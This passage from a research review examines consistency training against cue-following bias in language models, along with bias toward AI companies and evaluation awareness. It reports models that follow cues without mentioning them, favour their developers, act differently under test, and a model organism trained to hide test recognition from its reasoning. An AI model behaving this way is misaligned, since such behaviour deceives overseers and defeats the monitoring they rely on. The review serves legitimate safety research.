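| BCT | 84 | 6 | 60 | 5 |
| ACT | 84 | 6 | 68 | 7 |
| AttCT | 86 | 7 | 69 | 5 |
| RMCT | 91 | 12 | 81 | 7 |

Training made cue-induced errors less frequent but did not change how the cue causes them. On Gemma, the original model made 477 of these errors in this test, and the BCT models made about 274 each. Patching corrected almost the same share of errors in the original and BCT models, which is good evidence that training did not completely remove the source of the bias.

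The patching result is weaker evidence about the questions that training fixed, because patching can only correct errors that remain. Most of those came from held-out cues, on which training had less effect, so the heads might still have stopped responding to the trained cue in particular. But when only the remaining errors on the trained cue are counted, patching corrected 88 to 97 percent of them on Gemma and 72 to 85 percent on Llama, so the circuit still carried this cue when it caused an error. The Llama figures are based on few errors, only five for RMCT.

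After ACT and AttCT, Gemma's reader heads still attended to the trained cue on questions where the model had stopped following it, but about a fifth less than before. Where the model still followed the cue, their attention fell by 2 percent or less. The reduction probably doesn't fully explain why the model stopped following the cue, because it is only 25 to 29 percent as large as the difference in attention between cues that the original model followed and cues that it resisted. The comparison is also correlational.

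Masking would not be unusual for this kind of training. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues, who found that a common form of preference training leaves a model's mechanism for producing toxic text in place and only bypasses it.

### Locating the change with a layer swap

Patching shows that the circuit is still in use, but not where training made its correction. To locate the correction, Gupta and colleagues used a *layer swap*. They divided each model's layers into four blocks: two before the circuit, one containing it and one after it. They then copied the trained model's attention weights for one block into the original model. If the mixed model also resists the cue, that block's attention weights are enough to produce the correction.

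The table shows roughly what percentage of each trained model's fixes the mixed model reproduced. A fix is a question on which the original model follows a wrong cue and the trained model does not.

| Model and method | First block | Second block | Circuit block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 49 | 71 | 29 | 3 |
| Gemma, ACT | 49 | 51 | 38 | 2 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 60 | 60 | 18 | 0 |
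| Llama, BCT | 71 | 72 | 28 | 25 |
| Llama, ACT | 73 | 70 | 11 | 8 |
| Llama, AttCT | 72 | 70 | 14 | 7 |

The rows add up to more than 100 because either of two blocks may be enough to fix the same question. For ACT and AttCT, most of the correction happens before the circuit, which amounts to masking with a small $u$. But the circuit block reproduced 38 percent of the fixes for ACT on Gemma, so training may also have made the heads less responsive.

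BCT looks much the same on Gemma. On Llama, a quarter of its fixes can also come from the layers after the circuit, where a change could counteract a signal the heads have already passed on. That share is quite uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 15 to 36 percent and only one training run. RMCT can't be tested this way because it also trained weights outside the attention layers.

### Does BCT work differently inside the model?

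Gautam and colleagues reached a different conclusion about BCT. They ran Gemma 3 4B on 300 sycophancy prompts before and after each kind of training and calculated the average change in its activations:

$$\Delta^{(m)} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h^{(m)}(x) - h^{(\text{base})}(x)\big],$$

where $h^{(m)}(x)$ is the internal state of the model trained with method $m$ and $h^{(\text{base})}(x)$ is that of the original. Each $\Delta^{(m)}$ is a direction in the space of activations. To compare two of them, the researchers used the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

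ACT, AttCT and MLPCT changed the model in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 at the attention output of a middle layer. BCT's direction there was unrelated to theirs, and in a deeper layer it was partly opposite to theirs, with cosines between −0.22 and −0.45. Irpan and colleagues had also concluded that BCT and ACT learn different solutions, based on how each method's loss changed during training.

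The changes from all four methods nevertheless acted through the residual stream. When Gautam and colleagues added one of these directions to the original model and then subtracted its effect from the residual stream at a later middle layer, almost all of its influence on the answer disappeared. They also tested ACT on prompts where the original model gave the suggested wrong answer and the ACT-trained model was right. Copying the trained model's residual stream at layer 26 alone into the original model restored the correct answer on 78 percent of these prompts.

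None of this has to conflict with the circuit results. Two changes can point in different directions and still weaken the same heads. Suppose that a head's response to a cue is the sum of two internal quantities. One method changes them by $(-2, 1)$ and another by $(1, -2)$. The cosine between the changes is

$$\frac{(-2)(1) + (1)(-2)}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{5}} = -0.8,$$

so they are close to opposite, yet each reduces the sum by 1. Patching asks whether errors pass through certain heads, while the cosine compares everything that training changed, including changes that have nothing to do with cues.

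Another reason to doubt that BCT's distinct direction describes how it reduces bias is that BCT had almost no effect on bias in Gemma 3 4B. The model's BRR on MMLU was 52.0 percent before BCT and 52.4 percent after, whereas ACT lowered it to 0.1 percent. If the internal analysis used these same models, it compared three methods that had reduced bias with one that had not.

BCT may have failed because of its learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. For Gemma-2-2B, Gupta and colleagues chose a rate a hundred times higher than the published setting for Gemma 3 4B. At that rate, BCT cut the model's BRR from 54.0 to 14.5 percent. At a tenth of that rate, the BRR was 54.3 percent. Comparing directions would be more informative with a BCT model that resists cues about as well as the others.

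### Following a cue without mentioning it

Training may leave a bias in place but teach the model to stop mentioning the cue that triggers it. Imran and colleagues call such training *obfuscation*. It matters because people who monitor AI systems often read the model's written reasoning for signs of a bad influence.

They looked only at questions on which adding the cue had switched the model's answer to the cued option, and measured how often the response contained any text that would make no sense without the cue. The cue had apparently changed the answer to these questions, whereas a model might have good reason not to mention a cue that made no difference.

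BCT substantially lowered this rate in both Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, for the trained bias and on average across the five held-out ones. The models therefore became less likely to mention even types of cue that were absent from the training data. The control models showed that ordinary drift from fine-tuning was not the cause. The result is unsurprising because BCT's training targets never mention a cue.

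RMCT largely avoided the problem. It did not significantly lower the rate on any held-out bias, and it raised the held-out average in GPT-OSS. But it lowered the rate on the trained bias in GPT-OSS, perhaps because most of the sampled responses that mentioned the cue also followed it.

The rate at which a model mentions the cue can fall even if the model has not learned to hide anything, because training changes which questions the cue works on. Suppose a cue switches 100 answers and the model mentions it in 60 of them. If training fixes 50 of those 60 and changes nothing else, the model mentions the cue in 10 of the remaining 50 switched answers, and the rate falls from 60 to 20 percent. RMCT should be open to the same distortion, but on Llama it reduced the held-out biases about as much as BCT without a significant fall in the rate. This makes it less likely that the distortion explains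 the fall under BCT, but does not rule it out, since the two methods may have fixed different questions.

Reading a BCT model's reasoning is a poor way to check whether the bias is gone. Someone who saw fewer mentions of the user's opinion after training might conclude that the opinion mattered less, even if it still decided the answer to every remaining question.

### Relapse after ordinary fine-tuning

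Developers often continue to train a model after correcting a fault. If the correction only masks the bias, later training unrelated to cues might bring the bias back. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models for 125 steps on 2,000 ordinary instruction examples, and did the same with the original models. The table shows harmful-cue following on the trained cue, in percent.

| Model | Training | Before fine-tuning | After | Rise in points |
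|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 49.0 | 58.9 | 9.9 |
| Gemma | BCT | 11.6 | 18.5 | 6.9 |
| Gemma | ACT | 24.1 | 33.0 | 8.9 |
| Gemma | AttCT | 25.7 | 36.3 | 10.6 |
| Gemma | RMCT | 9.1 | 19.9 | 10.8 |
| Llama | None | 55.5 | 69.9 | 14.4 |
| Llama | BCT | 35.0 | 49.2 | 14.2 |
| Llama | ACT | 23.6 | 43.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama | AttCT | 27.4 | 42.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama | RMCT | 4.2 | 19.2 | 15.0 |

Most of ACT's apparent relapse on Llama seems to reflect a general drift toward following cues. ACT lost 62 percent of its improvement, but cue following also rose by 14.4 points in the original Llama, which had no correction to lose. After subtracting that drift, ACT's loss is 16 percent of its improvement, with an interval that includes zero. On Gemma, no method lost clearly more than the drift.

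The circuit study offers a likely reason for the drift. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, which had no assistant training, on about 200 generic assistant examples without cues. In chat format, the model then followed cues at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Patching eight heads that the researchers had found in the finished Llama assistant reversed 54 to 73 percent of the resulting errors. Generic instruction data can therefore bring these heads into use even if it contains no cues, and the 2,000 examples in the relapse test may have strengthened the heads' effect in every model.

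How much of the relapse counts as drift depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or odds. The RMCT-trained Llama's rate of following the cue rose by about as many percentage points as the original model's. But the original model's odds (the chance of following the cue divided by the chance of not following it) went from 1.2 to 2.3, not quite double, while the RMCT model's went from 0.04 to 0.24, more than five times as high. Subtracting percentage points assumes that fine-tuning adds the same amount at every starting level, which nobody has tested. Results are also worse on held-out cues, where Gemma lost 42 percent of its fairly small improvement from ACT and 50 percent of that from AttCT, even after subtracting drift. Both figures come from an earlier scoring method that misread some answers to few-shot prompts.

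The test may understate how easily further training undoes the correction, because the researchers froze the weights that consistency training had added and trained a new set on top. A developer who kept updating the same weights could overwrite the correction.

### Is removal the right goal?

Removing the circuit might be a mistake, because the same heads let a model use correct hints, and it could lose that ability without them. Gupta and colleagues came close to testing this by reducing attention to the cue to a tenth of its normal level in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, this removed 75 percent of the errors that "I think the answer is X" had added. When X was correct, it also removed 76 percent of the accuracy that the hint had added. In a smaller test on Llama, the corresponding figures were 85 and 60 percent. Consistency training also makes models benefit less from correct hints.

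The ability to use a user's hint is fairly crude, at least in small models. Gemma-2-2B picked the suggested option on 71 percent of questions when the hint began "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong", compared with 14 percent when there was no hint. A model that follows a hint despite such a disclaimer isn't judging how reliable its users are. Removing the circuit would therefore lose some correct answers but little ability to judge reliability.

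A better aim would be to keep the route from cue to answer but make the cue's influence depend on the evidence. Written reasoning seems to do some of this already. When Tulu-3-8B, an open assistant model built on Llama, reasoned before answering, it gave up a correct answer for the cued one on 10 percent of arithmetic questions, down from 84 percent. On knowledge questions, the share fell only from 92 to 64 percent. The model can check a hint by redoing the arithmetic, but it can't work out a fact it doesn't know.

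The objection is therefore right that removal should not be the standard, so evidence of masking doesn't by itself count against consistency training. What controls the masking matters more. A model could weaken a hint's effect because its own calculation contradicts the hint, because the hint comes before the question, or because the prompt looks like an exam. Patching shows how the remaining errors reach the answer, but it can't show which of these reasons made the other errors disappear.

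## Biases with no neutral version, including judgments about AI

BCT can train a model to ignore a user's guess because deleting the guess leaves a neutral prompt. With some biases, such as positional bias, there is nothing to delete. A request to criticize a politician has to name one, and most politicians belong to a political side. A complaint about an AI company could say just "a company", but the model may then assume some other industry, so the prompt still isn't neutral.

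A bias about authorship may or may not have a neutral version, depending on how the model can tell who wrote the text. If a spreadsheet names the model that wrote each answer, a developer can delete that column to get a neutral prompt. If the model being trained instead recognizes machine-written text by its style, the developer would have to rewrite the text, and the new version would have an author too.

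### Directional and symmetric targets

BCT and ACT use a *directional* target, where the response to one prompt stays fixed and training moves the response to the other toward it. A *symmetric* target moves both responses toward each other. RMCT can use a symmetric target by matching both rates to their average, though Imran and colleagues tested it only with a clean prompt as the reference.

A symmetric target makes good sense for the order of two texts. Suppose a model prefers text X in 80 percent of comparisons when X comes first and in 30 percent when X comes second. Let $t$ be its preference without any effect of order, and suppose that coming first helps a text by as much as coming second hurts it, $b$ points. Then

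$$t + b = 80, \qquad t - b = 30, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = 55, \quad b = 25.$$

The average of the two rates is the unbiased preference. A symmetric target could therefore address positional bias directly.

The same step doesn't work for companies. Suppose a model excuses a certain fault 70 percent of the time for AI firms and 40 percent of the time for other firms. If $t$ is now the rate at which it should excuse the fault, then

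$$t + b_{\text{AI}} = 70, \qquad t + b_{\text{other}} = 40.$$

These two equations have three unknowns, so they show that the two biases differ by 30 points but don't determine $t$. The model could be too lenient toward AI firms, too harsh toward the others, or both. A target of 55 is correct only if the two errors are equally large and opposite, and the two rates provide no evidence of that.

### Agreement is not fairness

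Training can settle at any rate of excusing the fault, as long as the rate is the same for AI firms and other firms. Copying the answers about AI firms leads to 70 percent for both, copying the answers about other firms leads to 40 percent, and matching the average leads to 55 percent. In the table, the assumed rate for careful reviewers is 40 percent, whichever firm committed the fault.

| Outcome | AI firms | Other firms | Gap in a paired test | Total distance from 40 |
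|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 40% | 30 | 30 |
| Copy the AI answers | 70% | 70% | 0 | 60 |
| Match the average | 55% | 55% | 0 | 30 |
| Copy the other answers | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Never excuse anyone | 0% | 0% | 0 | 80 |

A paired test gives a perfect score to every outcome except the original model. But copying the AI answers doubles the total error, because the model's answers now excuse other firms too readily as well. If the reviewers' figure were 70 instead of 40, 70/70 would be the ideal result and 40/40 would have a total error of 60. The paired test's scores would not change, because it doesn't use the reviewers' figure.

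Salary estimates raise the same problem. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) found that models overestimated salaries for AI jobs more than for closely matched jobs outside AI. Training that only brought the two estimates closer together could leave both too high.

Pres and colleagues recommend combining a consistency objective with an ordinary one, based on correct answers or an external reward, to avoid trivial solutions such as the one in the last row of the table. Somebody would then have to decide what a fair verdict on a company is in at least some cases, which gives up part of the advantage of training without labels.

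### Differences that should remain

A model should sometimes judge two cases differently. Suppose the law gives drug companies 15 days to report a safety finding but sets no deadline for AI companies. The invented company that waited three months then broke the reporting rule if it is a drug company but not if it is an AI company, and a model should say so. But the industry alone is no reason for the model to give different answers about how much harm the delay caused.

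In the 70/40 example, suppose relevant facts justify excusing AI firms 10 points more often. Then only 20 points of the 30-point gap are bias. Training for full invariance would remove all 30, leaving the model 10 points too harsh on AI firms relative to the others.

Pres and colleagues describe the more general requirement as *equivariance*, where a given change to the prompt should produce a corresponding change in the answer:

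$$f(g(x)) = g'(f(x)).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $g$ is the change to the prompt and $g'$ is the change that should follow in the answer. Invariance is the special case in which $g'$ changes nothing. If $g$ swaps two answer options, $g'$ swaps their letters, so the model still picks the same option. If $g$ swaps industries, people may disagree about what $g'$ should be, and consistency training can't determine who is right.

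Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) ran into this difficulty in *Value Leakage* when they tested whether models favour their own developers. In one question, a user considering an investment in a named AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. The chance of a crash is the same whichever company the user names. But a model might take the question to be about that company's prospects, in which case the name would legitimately matter.

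They therefore added a question without this ambiguity. The user shares a tweet that criticizes language models and tags one company, and asks how likely it is that any company will reach human-level AI with such models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave answers more favourable to AI when the tweet tagged Anthropic, their developer. On both questions, GPT models showed no bias toward OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

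A developer can also remove legitimate differences by writing the same facts into both prompts, for example that both companies had the same deadline. But each added fact makes the prompts less like ordinary questions, and so easier for a model to recognize as a test.

### A worked case from politics

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, provide the closest worked case. They paired 50 subjects associated with the American left with counterparts on the right, such as gun control with Second Amendment rights. They then asked models to describe each subject as good, bad, right or wrong, in five different wordings, which makes 1,000 pairs of prompts. They used two measures:

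- *Sentiment consistency.* A judge model reads both responses and looks for differences in framing, such as caveats that appear on only one side.
- *Helpfulness consistency.* A judge model grades each response separately on how fully it does what the user asked, and the researchers average the grades.

A model can do well on sentiment consistency by hedging about everything, or on helpfulness by writing propaganda for anyone, so the evaluation needs both measures. With the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses in its own app, Claude Opus 4.7's sentiment consistency rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent, but its helpfulness fell from 64.3 to 52.4.

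Despite its name, helpfulness consistency averages how much a model helps the two sides rather than comparing them. A model that fully helps one side and refuses the other gets the same score as a model that half helps both. Only the sentiment measure could reveal the difference.

They trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts. Half of these asked the model to say how good or bad something is, and the reward was higher for direct and substantive answers. The other half had the form "Tell me about" a topic. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one answer with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. The judge placed the trained model's response on a five-point scale between these two *anchors*, and the reward was a product:

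$$r = r_{\text{balance}} \times r_{\text{help}}.$$

The balance factor is 4 at the midpoint, 2 one step away and 1 at either end. The help factor is 3 for a substantive answer, 1 for fence-sitting and 0 for broken output. A balanced, substantive answer therefore earns 12, a substantive answer with a slight slant earns 6, and a balanced answer that sits on the fence earns 4.

This reward scores each answer separately against an outside standard, without comparing the model's answers to two opposing prompts. Symmetry should follow if every answer reaches the midpoint. The target is therefore neither directional nor symmetric in the sense above. It avoids the ambiguity between 70/70 and 40/40 because it specifies the level as well as the agreement.

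But the level is only as fair as the anchors. If the left-wing anchor is mild and the right-wing one extreme, the midpoint leans right. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the model would inherit such an asymmetry. They checked whether the two anchor answers differed clearly and leaned in the requested directions, but not whether they leaned equally far. A midpoint can also be factually wrong. Phan and colleagues themselves list false balance, giving equal weight to unequal arguments, as a manipulation technique. But they argue that the training affects only the contested gap between the two framings and leaves consensus positions alone.

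The table shows the results in percent for each wording, with GPT-5.5 as the judge instead of the Gemini model used in training.

| Wording | Sentiment before | Sentiment after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell me how good X is" (also in training) | 22.5 | 62.8 | 33.4 | 95.0 |
| The same, plus "Don't hold back!" | 12.0 | 67.2 | 43.8 | 96.5 |
| Write a paragraph | 32.2 | 64.8 | 54.6 | 92.0 |
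| Give evidence | 17.8 | 52.2 | 69.1 | 95.9 |
| Argue | 20.2 | 60.5 | 57.2 | 96.1 |
| Average | 20.9 | 61.5 | 51.6 | 95.1 |

The trained model beat every commercial model in the comparison on both averages. Its sentiment consistency rose by 40 points on the wording used in training and by an average of 36 points on the three wordings least similar to it. But the subjects may not have been new, because the training topics came from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, which probably covers many of the 50 pairs.

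### What the political benchmarks share with the training

Phan and colleagues also used benchmarks that they call out-of-distribution. On one, which Anthropic published, the model's even-handedness rose from 82 to 98 percent. This benchmark is worded quite differently, but it too pairs requests from opposing political sides and checks whether the model helps both, so it tests the trained bias on new prompts rather than testing a held-out bias.

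Another benchmark differs more from the training. The model chooses between outcomes that affect different numbers of people from different groups, and the researchers use its choices to calculate an exchange rate $r$, the number of lives in one group that it treats as equal to one life in another. They then average $|\log_{10} r|$, which is zero when the groups are treated equally. For race, the average fell from 1.58 to 0.52, which means that a typical exchange rate differed from equal treatment by a factor of about 38 before training ($10^{1.58}$) and about 3 afterward.

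Forced choices about lives look nothing like the "Tell me about" prompts used in training, so the change is evidence that the model learned more than how to handle the training templates. It is weaker evidence against test recognition, because a request to trade lives between racial groups is obviously a test. The comparison also lacks a control model given the same amount of reinforcement learning for an unrelated goal, so part of the change might come from fine-tuning in general.

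One category in this benchmark consists of 64 public figures, six of them AI agents, with the model's valuation of itself as the reference point. It improved from 1.55 to 1.18, less than race or political orientation did. The average combines the AI agents with the politicians and celebrities, so it can't show whether training on politics changed how the model values AI.

The training also moved the model's own political opinions, from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale calculated from policy choices, where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Donald Trump is at +9.7. Phan and colleagues point out that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus.

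### When the clean answer already has the fault

A clean prompt doesn't help if the model already answers it badly. Africa and Mani tested this with the models they had deliberately misaligned, each of which had one of four faults: reward hacking, broad misbehaviour after narrow training on material such as risky financial advice, reliance on accidental patterns in restaurant reviews, or sycophancy toward users who gave wrong answers to arithmetic problems. The table shows the average change in each fault's rate, in percentage points, over 20 runs per cell.

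| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehaviour | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Accidental patterns | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

BCT reduced sycophancy in 7 of its 20 runs, which is compatible with chance, so only ACT's increase in sycophancy is well established. Irpan and colleagues had found that both methods reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to their models, which were so sycophantic before training that even their answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic, and training reproduced that fault.

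That is slightly puzzling, because their example of a clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and gives the model no opinion to agree with. But they note that the sycophantic responses followed a rigid template of validation and praise, which a model might produce even when the user has offered no answer.

They propose a more general explanation, *distribution shift*, for the results across all seven methods. Five of the methods build training texts from the model's own output, for example by sampling several answers and keeping the one in which the model is most confident. The selection could favour bad answers. But the training texts could also differ as a whole from what the model normally writes, by an amount

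$$\Delta_{\text{dist}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $P$ is the distribution of the model's ordinary responses, $Q$ is that of the training texts, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them.

Africa and Mani found little sign that selection mattered for reward hacking. In one typical case, the share of misaligned answers varied only between 47 and 56 percent across score levels. Training on a single sampled answer, with no selection, worked about as well as choosing among up to 16. They conclude that the shift in the text is probably the main cause.

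This explanation fits reward hacking better than sycophancy. Plain self-training without selection lowered sycophancy by only 0.7 points, while choosing the most confident answer raised it by 4.2 points and having the model revise its own drafts raised it by 7.8. Africa and Mani attribute those increases to the selection and revision steps. ACT doesn't train on response text, so a shift in that text can't explain why ACT increased sycophancy the most.

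They also suggest that consistency training weakens faults that vary from one version of a prompt to the next and strengthens faults that are stable, which matters more for judgments about AI. The reward-hacking responses varied a lot, while the sycophantic ones were much alike. If a model is lenient toward AI companies in almost every version of a question, its leniency would be a stable fault. The results for finished assistants are somewhat reassuring, though. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the Llama models without assistant training, but changed it by only −0.2 points in the versions with it.

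### Evidence of favouritism toward AI

Finke and Casper measured favouritism toward a model's developer without needing a neutral prompt. In simplified form, their measure for a company is

$$\theta = (\text{own}_{\text{own}} - \text{own}_{\text{other}}) - (\text{rival}_{\text{own}} - \text{rival}_{\text{other}}).$$

Each term is an average favourability score. "Own" and "rival" refer to models from that company and from other companies, and the subscript shows whose scandals they discuss. Subtracting the rivals' scores allows for the possibility that one company's scandals are milder. On a scale where 1 is total partiality, the estimates were 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI.

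The subtraction handles legitimate differences between companies well, but it also hides any bias that all the models share. If every model excused AI firms more readily than drug firms, $\theta$ would still be zero. Trabelsi and colleagues come closer to measuring such a shared bias. When they changed only the job title, from a non-AI job to a matching AI job, the models' salary estimates rose by about 10 percent. But a job title can carry real information about pay, so the 10 percent is not all bias.

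Models also favour answers attributed to certain authors. Betley and colleagues asked coding agents to grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. Claude Code gave higher grades to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to answers labelled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. A developer can create a clean prompt here by deleting the labels, so BCT could in principle train against this bias.

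Preference for a style of writing is harder to isolate. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines tables of which model wrote each text and which model chose it. It reports that models share a preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. Earlier work by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, which it cites, found that models favour their own output when they act as evaluators. If the preference is shared, training pairs that swap one model's text for another's would not target it, so the pairs would have to contrast human and machine writing.

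None of these studies trains a model on one kind of judgment about AI and then tests it on another, so only analogy suggests that consistency training would reduce favouritism toward AI in situations it did not cover. Users' hints are a poor analogy, since training on them failed to reduce positional bias, which also has no neutral version. Politics is a better one, and the improvement there carried over to new wordings and a very different task. But that training relied on an outside standard of balance for every topic. To do the same for AI companies, a developer would first have to decide how critical a fair assessment of them should be.

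## Evaluation awareness and consistency shown only under test

A developer who had decided how critical a fair assessment of an AI company should be would still have to check whether training had produced it. The check would use test prompts, and a model that recognizes such prompts might be fair only on them. "Recognizes" can mean several things, however, and research on evaluation awareness measures at least four:

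- *Recognition when asked.* Someone asks the model whether a prompt or transcript comes from a test.
- *Internal representation.* The model's activations differ between tests and ordinary use in a way that a simple classifier can read.
- *Stated awareness.* The model mentions, without being asked, that it may be in a test.
- *Acting on it.* The model's answer changes because it recognized a test.

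A bias test is misleading only if the model recognizes it as a test and acts on that. The other three are easier to measure, and most published figures are about them.

### Recognition can rise while mentions fall

In 2025, models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use better than chance, though *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model did worse than a simple human baseline. Newer models do better when asked, but they don't necessarily mention tests more often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. When Britain's AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 did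 so 45.5 percent of the time. But Opus 4.5 raised the subject unprompted 11.0 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 only 2.3 percent, so counting mentions alone would have suggested that awareness had dropped by about four fifths.

The 45.5 percent doesn't show how often Opus 4.6 recognized a test while working on it, because the question itself raises the idea.

Developers still often rely on how often a model mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the rate of these mentions in safety evaluations with the rate on deployment prompts for the model Beam. The rates were similar except on a jailbreak test. The report adds that a lack of mentions is not evidence that a model is unaware. A high rate can be a serious problem in itself. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because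 the model mentioned being tested so often.

The AI Security Institute measures both kinds of recognition in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, and compares its tests with records of its own staff using Claude Code, a coding agent. It also distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If real users bring the same odd tasks, the model will be suspicious in real use too, so the test still represents real use reasonably well. Recognition is therefore a problem for a bias test only when the model suspects test prompts more often than ordinary ones.

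Models suspect to some extent that ordinary prompts are tests. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models put the probability that they were being evaluated at 15 to 55 percent, even when they were told in the system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) that they were deployed. Text in the style of an AI researcher raised the probability by 13 to 27 percent compared with ordinary text, whatever the model or system prompt. AI researchers write most bias tests, so their style could make the tests easier for models to spot.

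### Signals inside the model

The linear probes that separated tests from real use in the six open models of *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* came from 16 pairs of prompts, which the researchers took from earlier work. The prompts in a pair shared a task and differed only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". For each layer $\ell$ they averaged the difference in activations, and then measured how far a new prompt $x$ lay in that direction:

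$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\big(a_\ell(x_i^{\text{real}}) - a_\ell(x_i^{\text{test}})\big), \qquad s_\ell(x) = a_\ell(x)\cdot\frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell\rVert}.$$

Here $a_\ell(x)$ is the activation at the last token of the prompt, and a low score $s_\ell$ means the model represents the prompt as a test. The evaluation used real conversations from WildChat and prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. Random directions did not separate the two sets in the same way, so the separation isn't just a general property of the activations. But the headline score is for each model's best layer, and at several other layers, especially in the Olmo models, the probe did worse than chance.

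The developer of Olmo 3 also published versions of the model from different stages of training, so it is possible to see when awareness appears. The researchers gave each version 1,000 MASK prompts, three times each, and another model rated whether each response showed awareness of a test. The table shows the percentage of responses with any sign of awareness.

| Training stage | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
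|---|---|---|
| Base model, before assistant training | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| After fine-tuning on example responses | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| After preference training | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2 | 6.1 |

Almost all of these signs were weak or ambiguous. The base models answered without written reasoning, which gave them less opportunity to mention a test, so the rise may not come entirely from test awareness.

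The probe could already separate the two kinds of prompt in the base models. Fine-tuning on example responses improved the separation, and after that the direction hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between later stages. A finished assistant therefore probably already represents the difference between tests and real use before a developer applies consistency training to it. This signal may also be stronger in larger models. *Evaluation awareness scales predictably in open weights* used similar probes on 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and most consistency experiments used models toward the lower end of that range.

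The internal signal poorly predicts whether a model will mention being tested. On individual prompts, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the response's rating never exceeded 0.19 at any layer. In four of the six models, the peak was lower than for random directions. Yet when the researchers added the test-like direction to the activations while the model was writing, the average rating rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale in three of the four models they steered, and changed erratically in the other. Adding the direction can therefore cause a model to mention tests, but this may be because the direction represents the topic of evaluation. The experiment rated only what the models said about being tested, so it can't show whether the signal changes how they carry out a task.

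### A model that marks tests silently

To study recognition that a model doesn't mention, researchers need to know on which prompts it occurred. Donnelly and colleagues created such labels by training a *model organism*, a model given a particular trait on purpose so that researchers can study it. The training had two parts:

1. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional company whose "X100" models add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe that they are under evaluation.
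2. They trained the model to leave tests and the sign out of its reasoning but to keep putting the sign in its answers.

The table's figures are percentages. The first two columns of figures show how often the original Qwen model mentioned that it was answering a test question, or that someone meant to evaluate it. The last two show how often the trained model added the sign when its system prompt identified it as an X100 model. In the last column, the system prompt also stated that this was an evaluation.

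| Prompts | Original: "test question" | Original: intent to evaluate | Sign | Sign, told it is a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 34.5 | 0.0 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 43.0 | 2.5 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.5 | 14.0 | 5.0 | 94.3 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 7.5 | 9.5 | 14.8 | 62.1 |

The sign seems to track the idea of an evaluation, at least in part. Telling the model in the system prompt that the interaction was not an evaluation almost eliminated the sign, even on MMLU. The sign still appeared on 98.3 percent of MMLU questions when the model was told only that it was deployed. Across prompts, the sign correlated with the original model's remarks about test questions but not with its remarks about an intent to evaluate. The model therefore mostly marks text as a test when it looks like an exam. Training also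 rewarded the sign on benchmark prompts, which partly explains the rates near 100 percent.

Donnelly and colleagues also checked whether existing tools could predict the sign from the model's activations before it appeared. They tried three: linear probes, a method that translates activations into likely words, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. The best version of each had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 over four sets of prompts, where 0.5 is guessing. These scores overstate the tools' ability, because on one of the four sets the prompt's opening word alone predicted the sign with a score of 0.97. On two of the other sets, the best probe was close to guessing. Developers can't yet rely on these tools to tell whether a consistency-trained model silently recognizes bias tests.

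### Does recognition change the answer?

Evidence conflicts on whether awareness of being evaluated changes a model's behaviour. Schoen and colleagues (2025) edited models' written reasoning in scheming tests, which give a model the chance to act covertly against its instructions. According to *Xeno-Interpretability*, reasoning about being evaluated can reduce covert actions, and removing that reasoning can increase them. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the result is evidence that awareness affects behaviour, not only that the two are correlated.

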